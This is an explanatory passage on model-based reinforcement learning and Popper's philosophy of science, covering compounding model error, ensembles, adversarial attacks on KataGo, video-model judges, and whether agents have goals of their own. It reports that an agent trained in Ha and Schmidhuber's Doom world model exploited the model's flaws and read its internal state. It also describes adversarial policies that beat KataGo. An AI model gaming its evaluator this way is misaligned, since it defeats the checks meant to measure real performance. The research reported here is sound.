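Learned models are especially prone to *compounding error* because, after the first step, their inputs are their own predictions, which may be unlike anything in their training data. In 2026, Zidan and colleagues listed it among the field's persistent challenges.

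In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, starting many short rollouts from states the agent has visited in the real environment. Under their first, pessimistic analysis, it was best not to use the model at all. Short rollouts were better only when the researchers accounted for how accurate their models remained in practice after the policy changed.

In the example, stopping after five steps limits the error on the dome to 7.4 mm. But the agent then needs a value estimate for everything after the fifth step, as Dreamer does at the end of its rollouts, and that estimate can be wrong too.

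### Why the best score is often too high

Choosing the action with the highest score creates a problem even if the model is right on average. Suppose a familiar action is worth 2, and the model scores it correctly. The agent also considers some unfamiliar actions that are all worth 0, but the model's scores for these contain normally distributed random errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each unfamiliar action then has a 2.3% chance of outscoring the familiar one.

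With ten unfamiliar actions, though, the chance that at least one scores above 2 is 21%, and with a hundred it is 90%. The best of a hundred scores about 2.5 on average, although it is worth nothing. The agent picks it because the model's estimate is too high. A wider search makes this worse, since it gives the agent more chances to find a large error. PlaNet, for example, scores 1,000 candidates in each round.

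A training method that keeps improving a policy against the model can steer it towards the model's errors, instead of coming across them by chance. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, describe an agent that did this. In their task, taken from the video game Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

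Ha and Schmidhuber used recordings of random play to train a model of a game in which monsters shoot fireballs, then trained a small policy entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy could also read the model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes the case.

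Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called *temperature* controls how random its predictions are, and at higher temperatures the policy can't rely on a particular flaw. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested each over 100 episodes of the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
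| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210, more than the policy that had scored best in the model. But that policy may not have exploited any flaw in the model. According to the longer version of the paper, at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the policy never learned to dodge.

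With added noise, the policy trained at a temperature of 1.15 comfortably solved the task. But the policy trained at 0.10 scored higher in the model, so only testing in the real game showed which temperature was best.

### Using several models

In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of five networks, each on a different random sample of the agent's experience, and scored each plan using predictions from all of them. The networks' predictions tend to agree where the agent has a lot of experience and differ where it has little. On a simulated cheetah, the agent matched a strong model-free method with about an eighth of the real experience.

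Suppose five models score a familiar action at 2, 1.9, 2.1, 2 and 2, and an unfamiliar one at 6, 1, −1, 3 and 2. The averages are 2 and 2.2, so a planner that only averages would choose the unfamiliar action. A cautious planner could subtract the standard deviation from each average, which is 0.06 for the familiar action and 2.3 for the unfamiliar one. The adjusted scores are 1.94 and −0.1, so this planner chooses the familiar action.

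This guards against overrated actions but also rejects more good ones. If the unfamiliar action is in fact worth 6, the cautious agent will never learn that. Ensembles also can't detect an error that all their members share. Five copies of the Doom model trained only on random play might all wrongly predict that skilful movement puts out fireballs.

### Exact rules and a wrong evaluation

Go programs predict a move's effect on the board without error, because programmers supply the rules, but they can still badly misjudge who is winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

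Wang and colleagues trained an *adversary*, a program that learned only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary tricked a version of KataGo that played without search into passing too early. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

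The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour even on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time.

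KataGo's search can't easily correct the mistake because most simulations stop before the capture and use the network's value estimate. Averaging many estimates helps when some are too high and others too low, but here the network misjudges the same ring in position after position. The search also assumes that the adversary will play as KataGo would. A longer search does help, since some simulations eventually reach the capture, and its result then comes from the rules rather than the network's estimate.

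Later attempts to fix the weakness stopped the known attack but not new versions of it. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual kind of network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was to blame. The first result in the table comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues:

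| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These attackers all used rings, but the rings differed in shape or in the stones inside them. People find the variants equally easy to handle, but the networks didn't carry over what they had learned from one to the next. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move.

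The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. *Beyond the Board*, by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only meets an opponent with its own strengths and habits has little reason to explore positions that neither side would choose. That would also limit how much an ensemble could help, since its members could share the weakness. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which other teams trained, occasionally lost even to the adversary trained only against KataGo, and people have beaten both with the same strategy.

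### Video models as judges of robots

Researchers increasingly use learned video models to predict whether a robot will succeed at a task. Hou and colleagues describe several examples. WorldEval (2025) ranks robot policies, and successive versions of the same policy, using only predicted videos. A simulator based on Google's video generator Veo evaluates the company's Gemini Robotics policies, including their safety and their performance in unfamiliar conditions.

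Some evidence suggests that the predictions are good enough to be useful. In World-Gymnast, training a policy inside a video model worked better than imitating demonstrations or training in a conventional software simulator. PlayWorld's learned simulator improved the performance of real robots. However, WoVR (2026) treats the simulator's reliability as the main bottleneck. A video model can predict events that would not happen, and its errors accumulate over long rollouts, so a failed attempt may look like a success.

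Such mistakes don't always change how policies rank. Suppose one policy really succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%. If the video model turns half of each policy's failures into successes, the policies score 90% and 80%, and the better one still ranks first. But the ranking reverses if the model turns a quarter of the better policy's failures into successes and three quarters of the weaker policy's, perhaps because the weaker policy fails in ways that are hard to see. The better policy then scores 85% and the weaker one 90%.

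Training a policy inside the model could easily produce this kind of uneven error, because the policy earns predicted rewards for failures that look like successes. Some recent systems therefore keep checking how the robot actually performs. World-VLA-Loop (2026) uses the policy's failed attempts to improve the model, then trains the policy in the improved version.

### The model as a conjecture

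In Popper's terms, the model is itself a conjecture about what follows from each action. Only real trials can refute it, because the model supplies the results of simulated ones. If the Doom agent had practised for another million episodes in the model, the fireballs would have kept vanishing.

Popper wanted scientists to test a theory *severely*, by looking for predictions that would probably fail if the theory were false. Most of the agents above test their models less severely. They fit the model to whatever experience they collect, and they collect it mainly by choosing actions that look best according to the model.

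An agent that is only trying to earn rewards still tests its model's overestimates whenever it acts, because it prefers the actions that the model overrates. The model's underestimates go untested, as in Sutton's shortcut maze. The Doom agent didn't test even the overestimates this way, since its model was finished before the policy began training. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended repeated rounds of real experience for harder tasks.

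An agent also responds to a failed prediction differently from Popper's scientist. Training adjusts the model's weights a little to reduce the error, and a single surprise rarely refutes a model that predicts probabilities. This can be reasonable, since discarding the whole model over one bad prediction would waste most of what it had learned. But the repairs can be too narrow. Popper objected to *ad hoc* changes, which rescue a theory from a counterexample without improving its predictions of new cases. KataGo's extra training came close to this, because it dealt with the known rings but left the program vulnerable to slightly different ones.

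Exploration that looks for the model's errors is the nearest counterpart to a severe test. In the longer version of their paper, Ha and Schmidhuber propose rewarding the agent in the real environment for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, but they didn't test this. Chance can also cause large prediction errors. In the version of the maze where the lamp is lit half the time, even a perfect model can't predict the lamp, and an agent rewarded for prediction errors might keep visiting it forever.

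Rewarding disagreement within an ensemble avoids this trap, at least in principle. After enough visits, every model predicts a 50% chance that the lamp is lit, so the predictions match and the reward disappears. Ramanan Sekar and colleagues used this idea in 2020 in Plan2Explore, an agent related to Dreamer. Whereas a cautious planner subtracts disagreement from a score, Plan2Explore uses its model to plan routes to places where its predictors are likely to disagree, then goes there and learns from what happens. After exploring without any task rewards, it could learn control tasks almost as well as an agent that had received the rewards throughout.

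An agent that explores where its predictors disagree still can't look for errors they share. A separate program, rewarded only when KataGo lost, found KataGo's errors by testing it more severely than self-play had. That test took some computing time, but a robot whose models disagree about what lies beyond the edge of a table may have to drive off it to find out, which is the kind of trial that simulation was meant to avoid.

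## Whether this is variation and selection, and who sets the standard of success

Popper compared conjectures with mutations, and attempts to refute them with natural selection. An agent that tests plans in a model might therefore seem to continue natural selection by faster and safer means. Dennett holds a general version of this view. As Godfrey-Smith describes it, whenever something becomes better adapted, the improvement must ultimately come from a process of generating and testing. Bickhard and Campbell likewise argue in *Variations in Variation and Selection* that variation and selection can explain far more than biology and are the best explanation for why one thing fits another.

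For agents that run simulated trials, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent produces varied candidates without knowing which will succeed.
2. An inner test ranks them.
3. The agent keeps the winners, and later candidates build on them.
4. Earlier variation and selection produced the inner test.

This claim is stronger than the five conditions for a Popperian creature, which allow informed candidates and a test shaped by any kind of learning. An agent could therefore meet all five without continuing natural selection.

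### How blind the candidates are

Variation can be blind without being completely random. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, attributes the long dispute over Campbell's theory partly to a failure to define "blindness". He describes each idea by three quantities: how likely a person was to think of it, how useful it is, and how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. Roughly, an idea is blind if the chance of producing it is unrelated to its usefulness.

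PlaNet's first 1,000 candidates come close to this, because it draws them from the same starting distribution in every situation. From the second round on, it draws new candidates from around the sequences that scored best.

AlphaZero's candidates are much less blind, because its network's prior is informed by earlier games. In chess, the policy network solved more than half of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles without any search, so its top candidate is often right before the inner test begins. But an informed prior can also do worse than a blind guess. In the position with two legal moves, A was worth 0.1 and B was worth 0.6, so a coin toss between them would average 0.35, while choosing by the prior, which favoured A, would average only 0.20.

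This doesn't rule out selection. Natural selection can work on mutations biased towards useful traits, as long as some variants do better than others. But the better the candidates are, the less selection explains the result. If a prior gave 99% probability to the best move in every position, a search that confirmed those moves would contribute little to the quality of play.

### Campbell's reply

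Campbell knew that people and animals rarely search blindly, but he argued that their shortcuts contain knowledge gained from earlier blind searches. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of the book *Without Miracles*, quotes his claim that blind variation and selective retention are "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

AlphaZero's history partly supports him. Its priors improved because searches tried different moves and some did better than others, so the shortcut does store the results of earlier trials.

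However, the network doesn't store them blindly. For every weight, gradient training calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, then changes all the weights accordingly. It doesn't produce a variety of networks and keep the best. The starting weights are random, but training draws them only once and adjusts that one set.

A process that could only try random changes and keep the good ones would need far more trials than one that follows the gradient. In a network with 10,000 weights, for example, a small random change to all the weights helps about half the time. When it helps, it reduces the error on average by less than 1% as much as a change of the same size in the direction the gradient gives.

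Campbell could look for the blind search in how the training method was developed. People presumably tried many ideas that didn't work before they invented gradient training, and researchers still choose settings such as the step size by trying several and keeping the best. This is selection, but the researchers do it rather than the agent.

The reply also becomes harder to test the further back it places the blind selection. *Universal Selection Theory* raises the worry that a selection theory of knowledge may be true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried, but adds that the theory can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute. One such form is the claim that every improvement comes directly from selecting among blind variants, and gradient training is a counterexample. If the claim is only that blind selection occurred somewhere in the history of every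 improvement, almost nothing could count against it, because everyone who builds a program is a product of evolution.

### Selection and instruction

Biologists call the alternative to selection an *instructive* process, in which the problem shapes the solution. In the 1930s, for example, some biologists thought that a foreign substance acted as a template on which the body moulded a matching antibody. The theory of *clonal selection* replaced this idea. The body makes an enormous variety of antibodies in advance by partly random recombination of DNA, and the cells whose antibodies happen to match multiply.

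Cziko's *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, another chapter of *Without Miracles*, opens by claiming that wherever something in biology looked like learning, scientists first proposed an instructive theory and later replaced it with a selective one. They did so for the origin of species and for drug resistance in bacteria. Someone convinced by this pattern might expect all learning to turn out to be selection.

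We can read a computer program's algorithm to see whether it uses variation and selection, so we don't have to guess from the pattern of its behavior. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) gives a useful standard for an evolutionary process inside a brain. Something must make copies of itself that vary, and the copies must compete so that only some survive.

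PlaNet's planner comes closest to variation and selection. It keeps the best 100 of its 1,000 action sequences and draws the next 1,000 from around them. It repeats this over ten rounds, so each decision resembles ten generations of evolution. But after one action PlaNet discards the plan and starts again from the same initial distribution, so nothing that evolved during one decision is passed on to the next.

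The 2019 version of Dreamer improves its actor by instruction, because the slope of the predicted score shows which way to change an action and the actor can improve without trying alternatives. Selection would use only how well each attempt had done. DreamerV3 is closer to selection because it samples actions and makes those with better predicted results more likely, much as the law of effect describes.

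In AlphaZero and MuZero, the search divides its visits among competing moves, but a successful move doesn't produce varied copies of itself. The search then gives the network an exact target for each move, so the network is trained by instruction from the search. Hamidi and Deacon describe tree search as a guided search, different from evolutionary adaptation. They think it can find solutions quickly if the agent has an accurate enough model, a way to represent possible solutions and a feasible way to check them.

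Some planning involves no trials. *Dynamic programming* computes the values of all states from a complete model. In the maze, it compares the two turns at the start and picks the better one, but it doesn't generate varied candidates. In other problems, it doesn't compare options. If an action *a* scores −(*a* − 3)², the slope of the score is −2(*a* − 3), which is 0 when *a* is 3, so the planner can calculate the best action without scoring any others. Engineers use a more general version of this calculation for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

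The premise about the test's origin is also doubtful. PlaNet, Dreamer and MuZero learn their models by predicting what will happen and comparing the prediction with what did happen. The observed outcome serves as the right answer, and training adjusts the model to predict it more closely. So the test that selects among PlaNet's plans comes mostly from instruction.

Godfrey-Smith finds a similar mixture in animals. He agrees with Dennett that selection came first overall, but he thinks natural selection probably produced classical conditioning before trial-and-error learning. Classical conditioning is instruction rather than selection, because the animal picks up a connection that already exists in its surroundings. Hamidi and Deacon liken learning by gradients to Lamarck's theory of evolution and learning by random variation to Darwin's, and they think brains could use the two together. They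 review proposals in which patterns of neural activity copy themselves from one group of neurons to another, with better solutions spreading further. These mechanisms have worked in simulations, but Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they remain hypothetical in real brains.

Gabora (2013) objects to treating creative thought as selection for a different reason. An artist who draws several sketches judges each one by standards that the previous sketches have changed, so the sketches are not rivals in a single generation. This objection doesn't apply to PlaNet, which scores all the candidates in a round with the same model. It does apply to DreamerV3's training, because the same return can make an action more or less likely depending on the critic's estimate, which changes during training. Still, a changing standard doesn't by itself rule out selection, since organisms also change the environments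 in which they and their descendants compete.

The argument that these agents continue natural selection therefore works best for how PlaNet makes a single decision. It is more accurate to say that the other agents combine selection with instruction when they make decisions, and that all of the agents do so when they learn.

### Where the reward comes from

Natural selection has no goal. Hamidi and Deacon describe survival until reproduction as a *minimal criterion*, which organisms can meet in many different ways. Winfield's robot is a little like this, because its consequence engine blocks actions that fail and leaves the rest to the ordinary controller. The five learning agents are instead designed to maximize one quantity, which somebody has to choose.

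In machine learning, the designer sets the standard of success. The philosopher Julia Haas, in a guide for philosophers of mind also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, describes reward as how the researcher tells the agent what to achieve. For animals, she explains, the origin of reward is a puzzle, because nobody gives them points for eating an apple. An animal gets only the taste, and something in the animal has to treat that taste as good.

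One possible answer is that evolution produced mechanisms that turn sensations into pleasure or pain. This fits Dennett's speculative history of how creatures got their internal reinforcers. Haas describes another proposal, by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, that people set goals for themselves, such as going to graduate school, and find it rewarding to get closer to them. Both proposals could be true.

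An animal's standard of success has a history of selection or learning that an artificial agent's reward lacks. The maze agent can use simulation to find that going left is the way to get a reward of 4, but not to judge whether that reward is worth having, because the reward is already given when it simulates.

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) asks where a thinker's values are, and considers the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. In the maze, the agent's 3.6 for turning left is an expected value and the 4 at the exit is a reward. Simulated trials change only the expected value, unless the model's prediction of the reward was wrong.

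A single reward may also not express everything a designer wants. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) examines the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing a sum of rewards. In 2023, Michael Bowling, Abel and two colleagues proved that the hypothesis holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that, for any two outcomes, either one is preferred or both are equally good. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan doubt that people's preferences are always this definite. It isn't obvious, for example, how to compare a walk on the beach with a breakfast on a single scale, and happiness and justice may be even harder to compare.

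### Giving the agent a new task

Because the reward is separate from the rest of the model, a designer can give an agent a new goal by changing only the reward that the model predicts. The agent can then plan how to achieve it without relearning how the world works. Sutton discussed this as *taskability* in his work on Dyna.

A designer who wants the maze agent to use the right exit could change the predicted reward there from 2 to 10. With α at 1, one simulated step in the right corridor raises the value of continuing forward to 10. A second simulated step, at the start, raises the value of turning right to 9, above the 3.6 for turning left. The agent then takes the new route without any real trials. A plain Q-learning agent has no predicted reward to change, so the designer would have to solve the task for it and write the 9 into its table.

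The real reward has to change too. If the right exit still gives a reward of 2, the agent will record that on its first visit, and after a little more planning or walking it will prefer the left exit again.

The other agents are harder to redirect. A new reward predictor would change PlaNet's next plan, if the latent state contains the information the new reward depends on. Dreamer would have to retrain its actor, though it could do so inside the model. AlphaZero's network would keep valuing unfinished positions by the old rule, as in the example of Tibetan Go. MuZero may be the hardest to redirect, because it learned its model by predicting the old rewards and the values and policies that went with them. If the designer started rewarding it for entering the left corridor while the lamp was lit, its latent state might contain nothing about the lamp.

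### Agents that choose their own practice goals

Some agents receive a goal along with the state as input, and learn to reach many different goals. A program can then choose goals for the agent to practise. Hamidi and Deacon mention research in which an adversarial program generates goals to challenge the agent.

LEXA, which Russell Mendonca and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with a learned world model like Dreamer's. One policy, the explorer, uses the model to find situations likely to be surprising. Another, the achiever, uses rollouts in the model to practise reaching situations the agent has already come across. Nobody gives the agent a task during this period. Afterwards, a person can show it a picture of a goal, and it tries to reach that goal without further training.

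LEXA's practice goals are its own in one sense, since no person picked them and they depend on what the agent has found. But its designers decided that it should look for surprising situations and practise reaching them, and the agent can't replace novelty with another standard. LEXA has more freedom than the maze agent over which goals to pursue, though neither can change the standard by which its goals are judged.

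Popper thought people had that further freedom. In his 1977 Darwin Lecture, he said that all organisms are constantly solving problems, usually without being aware of them. Near the end, he said that natural selection had not removed the marvel of "the freedom of choosing our own ends and our own purposes" (reprinted in Marciszewski's *Karl Popper o ewolucji i cudzie emergencji*).

A hunger striker seems to show what he meant, since evolution made food rewarding and the striker refuses it for a cause. A defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that the striker finds the cause more rewarding than food. But if whatever a person chooses counts as the most rewarding option, no choice could be evidence against the hypothesis, and the broadest form of Campbell's claim has the same weakness.

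Popper's contrast can also be exaggerated. People don't choose their first ends, and they usually judge a new end by others that they already have. Someone who gives up a career to care for a parent is still acting on some of the values they already held. But people can criticize any of their ends, including the ones they started with. PlaNet can reject a plan for leading to a low reward, but it has no way to reject the reward itself.

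### Whether the agents have goals of their own

Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They acknowledge that it is notoriously hard to tell which systems have agency, and mention Dennett's puzzle of deciding whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has it. Philosophers who have considered reinforcement learning disagree more about what it takes to have a goal than about what the programs do.

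Patrick Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, are not. Both kinds of system learn to produce suitable outputs for their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. For example, it can favor a move that looks poor now but leads to a win later.

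Ruoss and colleagues' chess program is a difficult case for this view. It was trained by supervised learning on Stockfish's ratings of moves, and it plays at grandmaster level. It would not be an agent by Butlin's standard, but a network that learned to choose exactly the same moves by reinforcement would be. Someone who judges agency only by behaviour will find that odd. Butlin's defenders can reply that a thing's purpose often depends on its history, and that a stone shaped like an axe head by chance was not made for chopping.

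AlphaZero mixes both kinds of learning. Its network learns from targets, as in supervised learning, but the targets come from AlphaZero's own searches and the results of its own games. The whole loop is therefore sensitive to how moves affect the result, even though the network only learns to match its targets.

In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward in a model can act for reasons. PlaNet, AlphaZero and MuZero search forward when they choose, so they are candidates for this second kind of agency. Dyna and Dreamer's actor usually are not candidates, because they act on what they learned from earlier simulations.

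The maze shows why this is plausible. An agent that turns left because its model predicts a reward of 4 there would turn right if it predicted 1. The predicted outcome explains the choice, much as a reason would. One could object that acting for reasons also requires being able to judge whether they are good, and these agents can't judge the reward that way. The LoCA test raises a more practical problem, because an agent with outdated value estimates may act on a reason that no longer holds.

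In *Affording Affordances*, David Spurrett defines *preferences* as states inside a creature that represent possible actions as better or worse, whether or not the creature as a whole is aware of them. He argues that Dennett's Skinnerian creatures must have preferences, because they can't learn from consequences without registering whether things have gone better or worse than expected.

An animal can make some sensible choices without having a preference. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including other slugs' eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them, because a hormone stops their mouths from moving. The slug doesn't represent eating its eggs as bad, and it also misses any other food nearby. Rats can do better, and in experiments by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover they traded off sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system, changing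 levers as the amounts changed. Shizgal and Conover conclude that the brain must represent such different rewards on a single scale. Spurrett makes the weaker claim that a common scale is a good way to make such choices.

By this standard, even the Q-learning agent has preferences, since it stores 3.6 for one turn and 1.8 for the other. That seems right, and it shows how little a preference requires. Spurrett uses Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" for cases like this. But having a preference doesn't show whether the goal behind it belongs to the agent or to the designer.

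Where the reward is computed doesn't determine who sets the standard of success. Haas quotes Juechems and Summerfield's conclusion that an animal's rewards must be intrinsic, whereas a video game awards its points from outside. But PlaNet and Dreamer contain a reward predictor that scores imagined outcomes, and a designer could install a program in a robot that computes its actual reward from camera images. The reward would then be computed inside the machine, but the designer would still have chosen it.

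Hamidi and Deacon look for a deeper difference in the fact that living things must keep taking in energy and materials or die. They think any formal account of agency has to start from this fact. An organism's goals matter to it because its existence depends on them. But losing a game does not harm AlphaZero, whose computer will keep running as long as someone pays for the electricity.

This difference is real, but it is less clear that it decides who has goals. A robot that had to earn its own electricity would have something at stake, but it might seek that electricity with a very simple rule, like the sea slug's. A person can also pursue a goal that does nothing for their survival, as the hunger striker does. Hamidi and Deacon say their minimal account would not be enough to explain human agency.

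The agents' goals explain their choices, which for Butlin is close to what having a goal means. But the goals are not the agents' own in Popper's sense, because none of the five agents can revise the standard by which it judges its plans.

### The five agents and the five conditions

None of the conditions for being a Popperian creature depends on who set the standard of success, so an agent can meet them all while pursuing a goal that someone else set.

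| Condition | Dyna | PlaNet | Dreamer | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Partly: simulates actions one at a time, not side by side | Yes: thousands of action sequences for each choice | Partly: many actions over training, but not in each rollout | Yes: several moves, though it may ignore unlikely ones | Yes: several actions, mostly familiar ones |
| 2. Assessor | Yes, while simulating: predicted reward and next state | Yes: total predicted reward | Yes, in training: predicted rewards plus the critic's value | Yes: estimated values of the positions a move leads to | Yes, in deeper searches: predicted rewards and values |
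| 3. Selection | Yes, with a delay: changed values guide later choices | Yes: the best sequences determine the next action | Yes, with a delay: scores reshape the actor | Yes: it plays the most-visited move | Yes: visit counts guide its choice |
| 4. Sparing | Partly: only if it has simulated the relevant step | Yes, once its model is accurate enough | Partly: the actor doesn't check actions before taking them | Yes, in matches: it learned by losing to itself | Yes, but least reliably for unfamiliar actions |
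| 5. Origin | Yes: it records its model from real steps | Yes: it learns its model from its own experience | Yes: it learns its model and critic from experience | Half: it learns to evaluate, but people supply the rules | Yes: it learns both its model and its evaluations |
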